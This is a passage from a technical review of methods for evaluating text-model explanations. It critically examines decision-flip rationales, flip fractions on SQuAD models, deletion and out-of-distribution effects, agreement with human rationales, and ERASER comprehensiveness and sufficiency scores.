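$$\min_{D} |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad L_{e-D} \neq L_e$$

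Here $e$ is the text, $D$ is the set of removed words, $|D|$ is the number of words removed, and $L$ is the label the model gives. Solving this exactly means trying every combination of words. A 200-word passage has more than $10^{60}$ combinations, and testing only those of up to three words would take about 1.3 million model runs.

Li and colleagues instead trained a second network to choose which words to remove from hotel reviews. If removing a set of words $D$ changed the model's predicted rating, the network received a reward of $1/|D|$, which is larger when fewer words are removed. Otherwise it received nothing. The network was trained with the same kind of sampled gradient as Lei and colleagues' generator, but the model under study stayed fixed, so the method is post hoc.

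Serrano and Smith used the definition to test rankings of importance. If a ranking is good, removing its top few items should change the decision. They removed items in order of attention weight until the decision changed, then compared the number removed with the number under other rankings, including a random one. If another ranking often changed the decision with fewer removals, attention was a poor guide to importance. A ranking by gradients did so for more than half of the test texts in ten of the sixteen models whose encoders mix information between words. Serrano and Smith state that none of their rankings necessarily finds the smallest set.

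A small example shows how following a ranking can miss it. Suppose a passage gives the same clue twice, in words $a_1$ and $a_2$, and contains another useful word, $c$. Each variable is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is deleted. The model keeps its answer as long as the answer's lead over its closest rival is positive, and that lead is

$$6(a_1 + a_2 - a_1a_2) + 2c - 7$$

The bracket equals 1 if at least one copy of the clue is present, so the lead in the full passage is 6 + 2 − 7 = 1. Integrated gradients attributes 3 points to each copy and 2 to $c$. Deleting $a_1$ leaves the lead at 1, and deleting $a_2$ as well lowers it to −5, so the algorithm returns both copies. Deleting $c$ alone would have lowered the lead to −1 and changed the answer with one word instead of two.

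The attributions in this example are exact, so more steps or a better baseline would not help. In practice, using the Euclidean norm adds another source of error, because a word that supports a rival answer can rank near the top. Deleting that word strengthens the original answer, so more deletions are needed to change it.

A check that takes little computation would catch such words. After the answer changes, one can restore each removed word in turn and drop it from the rationale if the answer stays changed. This check would not fix the example above, because restoring either copy of the clue brings back the original answer.

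### How many words it took

Ramnath and colleagues define the *flip fraction* as the share of a passage's words that are in the rationale. They computed it for about 10,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. The standard deviations below are the square roots of the variances they reported, and the last column converts the means to word counts for a 200-word passage.

| Model | Mean flip fraction | Variance | Standard deviation | Words removed out of 200 |
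|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.072 | 0.030 | 0.17 | 14 |
| BiDAF | 0.161 | 0.064 | 0.25 | 32 |
| QANet | 0.165 | 0.065 | 0.25 | 33 |
| DCN | 0.215 | 0.059 | 0.24 | 43 |

Every standard deviation is larger than its mean. Since a flip fraction can't be negative, the values must be very uneven, with many small ones and some very large ones. BERT's mean and variance would be the same if 3.4% of its answers changed only after the whole passage was deleted and the rest changed after 4% of the words were deleted. The average of 14 words may therefore describe few questions. A median, or a plot of all the values, would have been more informative.

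With this many questions, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between BERT and the other models. The difference between BiDAF and QANet is small enough to be noise.

### Does a low fraction make a model explainable?

Ramnath and colleagues argue that a model is more explainable if its flip fraction is lower, which would rank BERT first and DCN last. Li and colleagues had similarly judged one model of hotel reviews less interpretable than another because it needed more deletions before its rating changed.

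The flip fraction depends on both the model and the ranking. Serrano and Smith held the model fixed and varied the ranking, so they could attribute a difference to the ranking. Ramnath and colleagues varied the model and used only one ranking method, integrated gradients. A difference between their models could mean that BERT concentrates its evidence in fewer words, that integrated gradients works better on BERT, or that BERT's answers change more easily after any deletion.

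A comparison with a random ranking would help separate these possibilities. If removing about 14 random words also changed BERT's answer, the low fraction would show that its answers are fragile and would be little evidence of the rationale's quality. The 2021 paper reports no such comparison, which weakens its conclusion that the models attribute their important features correctly.

Fragility did matter in Serrano and Smith's experiments. Some of the text classifiers they tested lacked the encoder that mixes information between words. These models changed their decisions after far fewer removals than models with the encoder, and even random removal mostly changed decisions sooner. They took this as a sign that the decisions were brittle. Serrano and Smith erased vectors inside the model instead of words in the input, so the result applies to BERT and DCN only by analogy.

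Treating a low fraction as a sign of explainability can also penalise a desirable property. If a passage states a fact twice, a model that can use either statement will keep its answer when one is deleted, so it will count as less explainable than a model that uses only one and changes its answer sooner.

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) tested how well the flip fraction distinguishes real explanations from random ones in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. They paired scores from methods such as LIME and integrated gradients with random scores for the same text, and counted how often each metric ranked the real method above the random scores. The flip fraction did so 68% of the time for BERT and 64% for a convolutional network, compared with 50% for guessing. Two metrics based on changes in the model's probability did so 74% to 77% of the time.

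The test assumes that the real methods are usually more faithful than random scores, which is plausible but not certain. Even so, the flip fraction seems a weak basis for judging a single rationale. For the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME's explanation ranked best of four by flip fraction but worst by a metric based on keeping only the top words.

Chan, Kong and Liang give one reason for the weakness. A classifier labels even an empty text. If it gives the full text the same label, the decision will be harder to flip, no matter how good the ranking is.

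### Deleting the answer

In extractive question answering, the model can only return words from the passage, so deleting the answer forces it to give a different one, regardless of how it found the first. When Ramnath and colleagues asked what Marie Curie was the first female recipient of, the rationale for BERT was just the answer, "Nobel Prize". In a 200-word passage, those two words would give a flip fraction of 0.01, an excellent score, even though they don't explain how the model found the answer.

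Always deleting the predicted answer first, without using integrated gradients, would produce low flip fractions for almost any extractive model. BERT's average of 0.072 may therefore be low mainly because its answer words rank highly. Ramnath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is why they also compare the rationales with human ones.

Deleting the answer doesn't always clearly change the model's prediction. The passage may contain the same word elsewhere, as with "white" in the Broncos passage. The blank also keeps its position, so a model could still select it. In "the first female recipient of the" followed by two blanks, the surrounding words show where the answer was. The paper doesn't specify whether the code compares positions or words, so it's unclear whether selecting the blank counts as a flip.

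A better test would delete only words outside the answer. A changed answer would then mean the model had selected another span even though the original was still available.

### What counts as a change

Ramnath and colleagues adopt a definition that requires the model's prediction to change, but they describe the algorithm as running until the model "predicts a wrong answer". The two rules are equivalent only if the model's original answer was correct.

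If the code compares each new answer with the correct one, the algorithm will usually stop after one deletion on questions the model originally got wrong, because it removes a word before it checks. The rationale would then be a single word whose removal may not have changed the answer. Based on the published exact-match scores, this would affect about a third of DCN's questions and 15% of BERT's. Excluding those questions would raise DCN's mean from 0.215 to about 0.32 and BERT's from 0.072 to about 0.08, widening the gap between them beyond what the table shows.

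Comparing each new answer with the model's own first answer solves the problem. This rule is also more useful because it lets the method explain wrong answers. Serrano and Smith state that their analysis does not depend on the correct labels.

The size of the change matters too. If a model first answers "gravity" and then "under gravity", its span has changed but its reasoning may not have. Serrano and Smith, whose classifiers chose among five or ten labels, warn that flips are probably too coarse a signal for tasks such as translation, where almost any alteration can change the output. SQuAD lies in between, since many possible spans in a passage differ only by a word at one end. Counting a flip only when the new answer has little overlap with the old one would avoid some false alarms.

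### Passages with holes

As with other deletion tests, an answer may change because text with gaps is *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the model's training data, and not because the evidence is gone.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) removes the highest-ranked inputs from the training and test data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls. Retraining accustoms the new model to the gaps, but its accuracy is an average over a dataset and doesn't explain an existing model's answer. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that the pattern of the gaps can also reveal the correct label, and the new model can learn to predict the label from that pattern. Similarly, a generator that selects words for an encoder can develop a code that signals the label through its selection.

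In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) kept the SQuAD passage intact and removed words from the question, starting with the least important, for as long as the model returned the same span. On average, only 2.27 words remained. For "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model still answered "Colorado Springs experiments" when the question had been reduced to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

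People's F1 fell from 80.6 on the full questions to 31.7 on the shortened ones. They preferred the shortened questions to versions cut to the same length at random only 54% of the time.

"Did" is sufficient here in the sense that the model gives the same answer, but few readers would accept it as a reason. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence, since the model was never trained to give low confidence on meaningless input. Alternatively, the model may have hardly needed the question, because the passage mentions only one thing that Tesla did with the money. In that case, "did" would be a fairly accurate account of how little of the question the model uses. The shortened question alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

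Their procedure is almost the reverse of the 2021 framework's, which deletes words from the passage, starting with the most important. It shows that a model can keep its answer after losing words a person would need, whereas the concern about flips is that the answer may change for no good reason. In both cases, the model's response to text with missing words is doubtful evidence of how it handles ordinary text.

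Feng and colleagues also found that a word's importance can change quickly as other words are deleted. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, after just one other word was deleted. The 2021 algorithm never recomputes its ranking, so it would miss such a change in the importance of a passage word.

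The researchers then trained the model to be unsure about the shortened questions. After this training, an average of 4.97 words had to remain for the model to keep its answer, human F1 on the shortened questions rose to 51.6, and the model's accuracy on normal questions did not fall. The training is useful to a developer, but it produces a different model from the one whose answer needed explaining.

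Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that for a single trained model, replacing the words clearly causes the change in output. The problem is that the model's response to unfamiliar input depends partly on things it did not learn from data, such as its random starting weights. People expect an explanation to show what the model learned to treat as evidence, which does not include these accidents.

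The choice of replacement affects accuracy. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies of BERT from different random starts, removed random words from the test texts, and compared five ways of filling the gaps. On short film reviews, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than BERT's mask symbol did. The same words were missing, so the extra loss came from the replacement. If the zeros in the 2021 framework are zero vectors, some of its flips probably have the same cause. Hase and colleagues recommend using the mask symbol or blocking the model's attention to the removed words.

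Their more effective remedy was to add a copy of every training text with the same label but most of its words removed. Accuracy on normal texts fell by 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on texts with gaps rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the type of replacement used for removed words made almost no difference. Like the repair by Feng and colleagues, this remedy requires a new model.

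For an existing model, the options are a less disruptive replacement and random deletions as a control. Neither removes the problem completely.

### Searching for a better set

A researcher can also search directly for a set of words that has the desired effect, without ranking the words. Hase and colleagues compared several such searches against integrated gradients and LIME, allowing each method up to about 1,000 passes through the model. The simplest search tried random sets of words and kept the best.

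Random search did much better than integrated gradients. On MultiRC, removing the words chosen by integrated gradients lowered BERT's confidence by 15.5 points on average, while removing those found by random search lowered it by 35.3. The comparison favours random search, which could test each set on the same measure used to compare the methods. It may also have found sets that confuse the model instead of removing its evidence. But on models trained to handle missing words, random search still lowered confidence more, by 22.2 points compared with 11.8 for integrated gradients. The sets chosen by integrated gradients are therefore probably often far from the best available.

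*Input mask optimisation* replaces the trial and error with gradients. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, give each word $i$ a mask value $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1. They use it to mix the word's vector $x_i$ with that of an uninformative padding symbol, $b_i$:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \lambda_i x_i + (1 - \lambda_i) b_i$$

At $\lambda_i = 1$ the word is intact, and at 0 it is gone. A second text, $\tilde{x}^c$, uses the opposite mask, so it contains whatever the first one leaves out. The method then adjusts all the mask values together to minimise

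$$-\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}) + \mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}^c) + \alpha\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2 + \Omega_\sigma$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the log probability of the label being explained. The first term rewards a mask whose words are sufficient for the label, and the second rewards one whose words are necessary. The third keeps the mask small. The last term, $\Omega_\sigma$, encourages neighbouring words to have similar values, so the result tends to be phrases. The 2021 algorithm requires only that the words be necessary, and it often returns scattered words.

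Brinner and Zarrieß tested the method on a BERT model that classifies film reviews. They removed between 5% and 95% of the words in order of importance and averaged the drop in the model's confidence. The average drop was 0.52 for the optimised mask and 0.30 when they left the second term out of the objective.

For integrated gradients, summing the signed attributions in each word's vector gave 0.53, while taking the norm gave 0.27. On this test, keeping the sign helped as much as optimising a mask, and it takes no extra computation. Ramnath and colleagues used the norm, so their flip fractions might have been lower with signed scores. But a film review with two possible labels is a much simpler case than a SQuAD passage, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

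Brinner and Zarrieß did not try question answering, and their objective would not solve the problem of the deleted answer. A mask that kept only "Nobel Prize" would leave the model with nothing else to choose, and a mask that removed only those words would make that answer impossible, so the answer alone would satisfy both main terms of the objective. Mask optimisation would also have to leave the answer in place and mask only the rest of the passage.

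The methods differ in how much computation they need. For a 200-word passage, the 2021 framework uses 50 forward passes and 50 backward passes to compute the scores, then one forward pass for each deleted word. Deletion adds an average of 14 forward passes for BERT and 43 for DCN, or 200 if the answer never changes. The total is usually between 110 and 150 passes, compared with up to about 1,000 in the searches by Hase and colleagues. Optimising a mask takes hundreds of forward and backward passes, which can take two to three minutes per text for BERT.

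## Comparing extracted rationales with human ones

A flip fraction may be low only because the algorithm deleted the answer itself, so Ramnath and colleagues also asked people which words mattered and measured how well the extracted rationales matched their choices.

The researchers picked 500 SQuAD questions at random, split equally among "what", "where", "which", "who", "when", "why" and "how". Two annotators saw each passage, question and answer, and marked the words and phrases they considered most important for reaching the answer. The researchers told them not to mark only the answer. The annotators then discussed their differences, and the researchers dropped the questions on which the annotators could not agree. The comparison leaves out stop words (common words such as "the" and "of").

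Ramnath and colleagues don't report how many disputed questions they dropped, or how well the annotators agreed before the discussion. Dropping those questions probably left the ones with the most obvious evidence. The initial agreement would have shown how closely one person's rationale matches another's, which is a fairer standard for a model than a perfect match.

### Marie Curie's prize

One of the questions is "What was Maria Curie the first female recipient of?" Without stop words, the human rationale has seven words: "Maria", "Curie", "first", "female", "recipient", "Nobel" and "Prize". Precision is the share of words in the model's rationale that people also marked, and recall is the share of words people marked that the model's rationale also contains. Ramnath and colleagues calculated each measure with and without the words of the answer.

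| Model | Extracted words | Precision, recall with answer | Precision, recall without answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Nobel, Prize | 2/2, 2/7 | 0/0, 0/5 |
| BiDAF | female, recipient, Nobel | 3/3, 3/7 | 2/2, 2/5 |
| QANet | Maria, Skłodowska-Curie, female, Nobel, Prize | 5/5, 5/7 | 3/3, 3/5 |

In the table, "Skłodowska-Curie" counts as a match for "Curie". BiDAF's row is based on the highlighted phrase "female recipient of the Nobel". Ramnath and colleagues' comments list only "Maria" and "first" as missing from BiDAF's rationale, which would make its recall 5/7 if the answer is counted. DCN's rationale included "Maria" and "female", but also "most famous people born", which is unrelated to the prize.

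BERT's rationale is empty once the answer is left out, so its precision is zero divided by zero. Ramnath and colleagues don't explain how they scored such cases, although the choice could greatly affect the averages.

### The results

The full study gave these percentages:

| Model | Precision with answer | Precision without answer | Recall with answer | Recall without answer | F1 with answer | F1 without answer |
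|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.9 | 22.8 | 17.45 | 5.1 | 29.1 | 8.3 |
| BiDAF | 85.8 | 29.4 | 19.8 | 8.7 | 32.2 | 13.4 |
| QANet | 83.1 | 28.3 | 19.6 | 8.2 | 31.7 | 12.7 |
| DCN | 65.1 | 22.7 | 26.9 | 14.4 | 38.1 | 17.6 |

Most of the agreement between extracted and human rationales comes from the answer itself. When the answer is excluded, precision falls by 72 points for BERT, 42 for DCN, and somewhere in between for the other two models. The Marie Curie example is more favourable than most, since QANet's recall there is 71% with the answer included, compared with an average of 19.6%.

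The table's numbers do not match other parts of the paper. The abstract gives a precision of about 40% to 80% and a recall of 6% to 19%, which match neither the table's figures with the answer nor those without it. The text describes precision as reasonably high both with and without the answer, with a drop of about 10% to 20% between them. In the table, recall drops by 11 to 13 points, so that sentence may have been meant for recall. The introduction gives BERT a precision of 80% and DCN a recall of 0.18, close to the top figures in the abstract, so the abstract and introduction may both describe an earlier version of the analysis. The table seems more reliable, because its F1 scores agree with its precision and recall to within half a point.

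The low precision without the answer is hard to interpret because of the empty rationales. Suppose 60% of BERT's rationales contained only the answer and scored zero, while the other 40% had an average precision of 57%. The overall average would be the reported 22.8%. BERT's score would then be low mainly because most of its rationales had no other words, not because it relied on the wrong ones.

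The study also has no chance baseline. If people marked five words besides the answer in a passage with 100 content words, randomly chosen words would have a precision of 5%, so even 23% is probably well above chance.

### Why recall was bound to be low

Suppose a model's rationale has $r$ words, the human one has $h$, and they share $o$. Then precision is $P = o/r$ and recall is $R = o/h$, so

$$R = P \cdot \frac{r}{h} \le \frac{r}{h}$$

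Precision can't exceed 1, so recall can't exceed the length of the extracted rationale divided by the length of the human one. For the Marie Curie question, BERT's two words covered 2/7 of the human rationale, the most that two words could cover. Even with perfect precision, a two-word rationale compared with a seven-word one has an F1 score of 4/9, or 44%.

The algorithm stops at the first decision flip, which keeps $r$ small. A better ranking would change the answer with fewer deletions, lowering the limit further. Shorter rationales score better on flip fraction but worse on recall, and the two measures rank the four models in almost exactly opposite orders. BERT has the lowest flip fraction and recall, and DCN has the highest.

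Dividing average recall by average precision gives a rough estimate of $r/h$. With the answer included, the estimate is 0.18 for BERT, 0.23 for BiDAF, 0.24 for QANet and 0.41 for DCN. BERT's recall of 17.45% is therefore close to the maximum possible for rationales of that length.

The length of DCN's rationales is enough to explain why it has the highest recall. Without the answer, DCN and BERT have almost the same precision, 22.7% and 22.8%, but DCN's recall is nearly three times as high because its rationales contain more words. Ramnath and colleagues instead suggest that DCN's recall is highest because it compares question and passage in a simpler way than the other models.

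If people typically marked about seven content words, then by this estimate BERT's typical rationale had only one or two. This supports the earlier suspicion that a few very long rationales raised its average flip fraction.

A fairer comparison would use rationales of equal length. Integrated gradients ranks all the words, so a researcher can take as many top-ranked words as people marked. DeYoung and colleagues propose measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every cut-off in the ranking, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one. Ramnath and colleagues had the scores needed for either comparison.

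### Poor reasoning or different questions?

Ramnath and colleagues take the low recall as evidence about the models, concluding that they perform about as well as people but that their rationales differ widely from human ones. Brinner and Zarrieß similarly treat strong overlap with human rationales as a good sign that a method has selected sensible words. The limit on recall doesn't explain irrelevant words such as "most famous people born", which lower precision. But the extraction method could be at fault, for example because it ignores the sign of the attributions.

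The low recall could also arise because the algorithm and the annotators selected words by different criteria. The algorithm looks for words whose removal changes the answer, whereas the annotators chose words that would show a reader why the answer is right, which requires connecting Curie with the prize. A model could use "first", "female" and "recipient" as the annotators did and still change its answer when "Nobel Prize" is removed. The algorithm would then stop before it reached those three words. The instruction not to mark only the answer increased the difference, because it ruled out the rationale that the algorithm extracted from BERT.

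Human rationales sometimes do poorly on deletion tests too. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) tested them on six datasets with several models, including RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Removing the human rationale lowered RoBERTa's probability for its prediction by 0.3 to 0.5 on average, depending on the dataset. RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but on five of the six datasets the human rationale alone supported its predictions less well than it supported the predictions of much simpler classifiers.

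Some of these failures came from the annotators. For a claim about the year an album came out, the annotators didn't mark the album's title. When the model received only the marked words, its probability for the original prediction fell by 0.995. In a comment containing two insults, the annotators marked only one, and removing it lowered the probability by 0.001.

The difference between the two questions and the limit on recall together explain most of the low recall, whether or not the models reason well. BERT, for example, may have used "female" and "recipient", or it may have found "Nobel Prize" without them.

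A direct test would delete the human rationale but leave the answer in the passage. If BERT still marked "Nobel Prize", it did not rely on that rationale. Glockner and colleagues ran a similar test on MultiRC, and BERT rejected most of the true answers, so on that task it usually relied on the evidence that people had marked.

### The wording of the instructions

The instructions have a measurable effect. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) gave 100 sentences from film reviews and 100 common-sense questions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Three workers annotated each text under each of seven sets of instructions.

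They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of words on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two people each mark 10 words of a 100-word text and have seven in common. They agree on those seven and on the 87 that neither marked, so $p_o$ is 0.94. They would agree on 82% of the words by chance, so $p_e$ is 0.82 and kappa is 0.67.

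For each film-review sentence, Chiang and Lee compared the words the workers chose with the same number of top-ranked words from an attribution method. The table shows four of the seven instructions.

| Instruction | Share of words people marked | Kappa with integrated gradients | Kappa with plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark words that support the sentiment | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Mark words critical for predicting it | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
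| Mark words whose removal would lower your confidence | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Mark supporting parts, with long phrases as examples | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

The removal instruction is the closest of the four to the definition of a necessary word, and it produced the shortest rationales and the best agreement between workers. Integrated gradients also got its best score under this instruction. It beat plain gradients here but lost to it under the other three, so the wording of the instruction can change which method looks more plausible. The kappas are somewhat inflated because, for each text, Chiang and Lee used the worker who agreed best with the method.

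Ramnath and colleagues asked annotators for the words that were "most important to arrive at the answer", which is closer to the vaguer instructions. If they had asked which words would make the answer uncertain when removed, the human rationales would probably have been shorter and recall higher. Even then, the annotators would have judged the effect on their own confidence, which can differ from the effect on BERT's.

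### How far people disagree

DeYoung and colleagues report kappas for annotator agreement of 0.62 for BoolQ, 0.73 for MultiRC and 0.85 for FEVER. The BoolQ figure may be too high, because it compares each of three annotators with a majority vote that includes that annotator's own vote. In MultiRC and FEVER, the human rationales consist of whole sentences, so the annotators could not disagree about which words within a sentence mattered.

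Agreement can be much lower on harder material. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) reports an average kappa of 0.36 for claims about climate change, between three annotators whom Brandl and Eberle recruited and instructed themselves. Part of the difficulty was that the claims could be vague. One stated that the polar bear population had been growing, but gave no period or place. Expertise doesn't remove the problem, since *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) reports low agreement between two legal experts on 76 items from human rights cases.

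People can also agree on an answer but not on the reasons for it. In an example from *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), every annotator judged that "A cause for fan excitement can be wrecks" followed from a sentence about wrecks exciting fans. Their agreement on which words to highlight was only 0.08, where 0 is chance level.

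High agreement between two annotators may partly reflect shared instructions. For *LiTEx* (2025), two people highlighted words in 201 items from e-SNLI. Their overlap with each other, the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked, was 0.889. Their overlap with the dataset's original highlights was only 0.659 and 0.712. They had also seen a written explanation for each item, so they knew what to look for.

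When annotators mark different words, researchers have to combine their choices into one reference rationale, and the method they use affects the scores. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) compares keeping every word that anyone marked with keeping only the words that everyone marked. If two people mark six words each and share four, the first rule gives eight words and the second gives four. A model's rationale containing only two of the shared words would have a recall of 25% under the first rule and 50% under the second. Ramnath and colleagues settled differences by discussion, which in this example could produce a reference rationale of four to eight words.

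### What human rationales cost

Chiang and Lee paid only $0.08 per short text and expected each to take 30 to 40 seconds. At that rate, two annotations for each of 500 texts would cost $80, but SQuAD passages would cost more because they are several times longer.

Checking the work is harder. Chiang and Lee warned workers that they would reject any annotation with no words marked, but about 17% of the annotations for the common-sense questions were still empty when they accepted workers with an approval rate above 80%. Raising the threshold to 95% reduced this to about 1.7%, but some workers still marked only the first word or picked words at random. Chiang and Lee eventually selected reliable workers by hand.

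*An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) describes a more elaborate procedure, in which annotators rated each rationale on whether a person could make the prediction from it alone and whether it contained unnecessary words. Rationales with low ratings were corrected, and senior annotators then scored them again.

The 2021 framework can extract a rationale without human annotations. But anyone who repeats the human comparison on a new dataset has to collect new human rationales, which weakens the framework's advantage over adversarial test sets.

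### Language models and human rationales

Brandl and Eberle asked four open-weight language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to classify a text and then list the words that supported their answer. On English film reviews, most kappas between the models' words and the human rationales were between 0.4 and 0.6. On long news articles about forced labour, they ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, depending on the model and the type of abuse. On the climate claims, they ranged from 0.12 to 0.24. Even 0.24 is far from perfect agreement, but people reached only 0.36 with each other on those claims.

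Brandl and Eberle also applied two attribution methods that use gradients or pass relevance back through the network. The highest-ranked items were often the start-of-text marker or a source label such as "Reuters". A language model may need the start marker internally, but no person would include it in a rationale. Low agreement with people then shows only that the method scores everything the model uses, including parts of the input that aren't evidence.

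Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues come closer to the idea of a decision flip in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). They asked ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models to edit a text as little as possible so that their own classification of it would change. They then measured precision, the share of edits that fell within the human rationale. They didn't use recall because it would reward longer edits, which conflicts with the aim of keeping edits minimal. The same conflict affects the recall figures of Ramnath and colleagues.

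The tasks were judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Average precision ranged from 0.26 to 0.34 for the smallest models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) and from 0.50 to 0.59 for the largest (70 to 72 billion). The larger models' edits also changed the classification far more often. On film reviews, the success rate rose from 4% to 89% for Llama and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. In this experiment, the models that were better at changing their own answers also tended to edit the words people had marked.

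Changing the prompt could make the edits match human judgement better but change the model's answer less often. When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to list the important words first and then edit only those, precision was the highest of three prompts in 15 of 20 comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews, precision rose from 0.43 with the basic prompt to 0.60, but the share of edits that changed the model's classification fell from 92% to 82%.

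## Testing whether a rationale predicts the model's behaviour

Researchers test a rationale by using it to predict how the model will behave when its input changes, then running the model on the changed input to check the prediction. They do this because nobody has a record of the model's true reasons, and comparing the rationale with a human one doesn't show whether the model used it.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

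The most common scores of this kind come from the ERASER benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues and measure the effect of deleting words. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model gives to its answer $j$ when it reads the whole text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the rationale. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without it. Its sufficiency score is close to zero, because the rationale alone makes the model about as confident as the full text does. The second name is confusing, since a high sufficiency score means that the rationale is *not* sufficient. Both scores track the probability of the original answer, even if the model now prefers another one.

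Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answer. Its confidence falls to 30% when the rationale is removed from the passage, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. With only the rationale, its confidence is 85%, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. If the passage repeated the evidence elsewhere, confidence without the rationale might stay at 88%. Comprehensiveness would then be only 0.02, while sufficiency would still be 0.05.

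These scores are graded versions of the definitions of necessary and sufficient words. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) uses yes-or-no versions, which record only whether the answer changes. The graded scores also capture drops in confidence that don't change the answer. Each graded score takes one extra run of the model, whereas finding the flip fraction takes one run per deleted word.

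When a method only ranks the words, the researcher has to choose how many of the top-ranked words to count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues first suggest using the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) objects that this makes scores incomparable across datasets, and that the length is hard to choose without human rationales. DeYoung and colleagues report results averaged over several lengths, from the top 1% of the words to the top 50%.

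"Soft" versions of both scores avoid the cut-off by blanking out part of each word's vector instead of deleting whole words. A word with an importance score of 0.8 loses about 80% of the numbers in its vector in the comprehensiveness test and keeps about 80% of them in the sufficiency test. Zhao and Aletras introduced these versions in 2023, and *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) includes them.

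DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of scoring words on seven datasets. The table gives their results for a BERT-based model on MultiRC. They measured agreement with human rationales by the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Source of the word scores | Agreement with human rationales | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gradients | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
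| LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| Random | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

Attention agreed best with people, but removing the words it ranked highest affected the model little more than removing random words. LIME agreed with people least of the three methods but had by far the highest comprehensiveness. This pattern mostly holds across the seven datasets. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six, and attention agreed best with the human rationales on five. Plausibility and deletion tests would therefore often lead a researcher to choose different methods.

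LIME's negative sufficiency means that the model was more confident in its answer when given only the words LIME selected than when given the whole passage. The rest of the passage may have contained evidence against the answer, or the higher confidence may have come from giving the model fragments unlike its training data.

### Why deletion scores favour deletion methods

LIME has an advantage in this comparison because it computes its scores by removing words from the text, as the comprehensiveness test does. Attention and gradient scores come from the intact text, so neither is based on the model's output when words are missing.

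In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) collected candidate rationales for each text from six scoring methods, at different lengths, both as scattered words and as single phrases. They masked each candidate in turn, measured how much the model's output changed, and kept the candidate that changed it most. They then evaluated the chosen rationales with versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

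They normalise both scores. Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when the rationale is removed, divided by the fall when the entire text is blanked out, so a score of 1 means that both reduce confidence equally. They also reverse sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores. In the table, "best fixed" is the best result from using one scoring method, length and type of rationale for the whole dataset.

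| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, best fixed | Comprehensiveness, chosen per text | Sufficiency, best fixed | Sufficiency, chosen per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| AG (news topics) | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| MultiRC | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Comprehensiveness rose on all four datasets. This was almost inevitable, because choosing the candidate with the largest effect is nearly the same as choosing the one with the highest comprehensiveness score. Sufficiency, which was not used to choose the candidate, fell on all four.

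The chosen rationales were also shorter, which Chrysostomou and Aletras think explains the lower sufficiency. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because sufficiency for scattered words on MultiRC also fell, from 0.12 to 0.09, when they kept the length fixed and chose only the scoring method for each text. Comprehensiveness still rose, from 0.42 to 0.59.

The framework of Ramnath and colleagues would have a similar advantage, because it stops only when another answer overtakes the original one. At that point the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the original answer has a probability of at most 0.5. If the model's confidence was $p$ at the start, then

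$$\text{comprehensiveness} \ge p - 0.5$$

For an answer with an initial confidence of 0.9, the comprehensiveness score is at least 0.4 whenever the deletions change the answer. This is true even if the algorithm deletes words in random order, though it would usually need to delete more of them. A high score is therefore weak evidence for such a rationale unless the researcher compares it with the score for the same number of random words.

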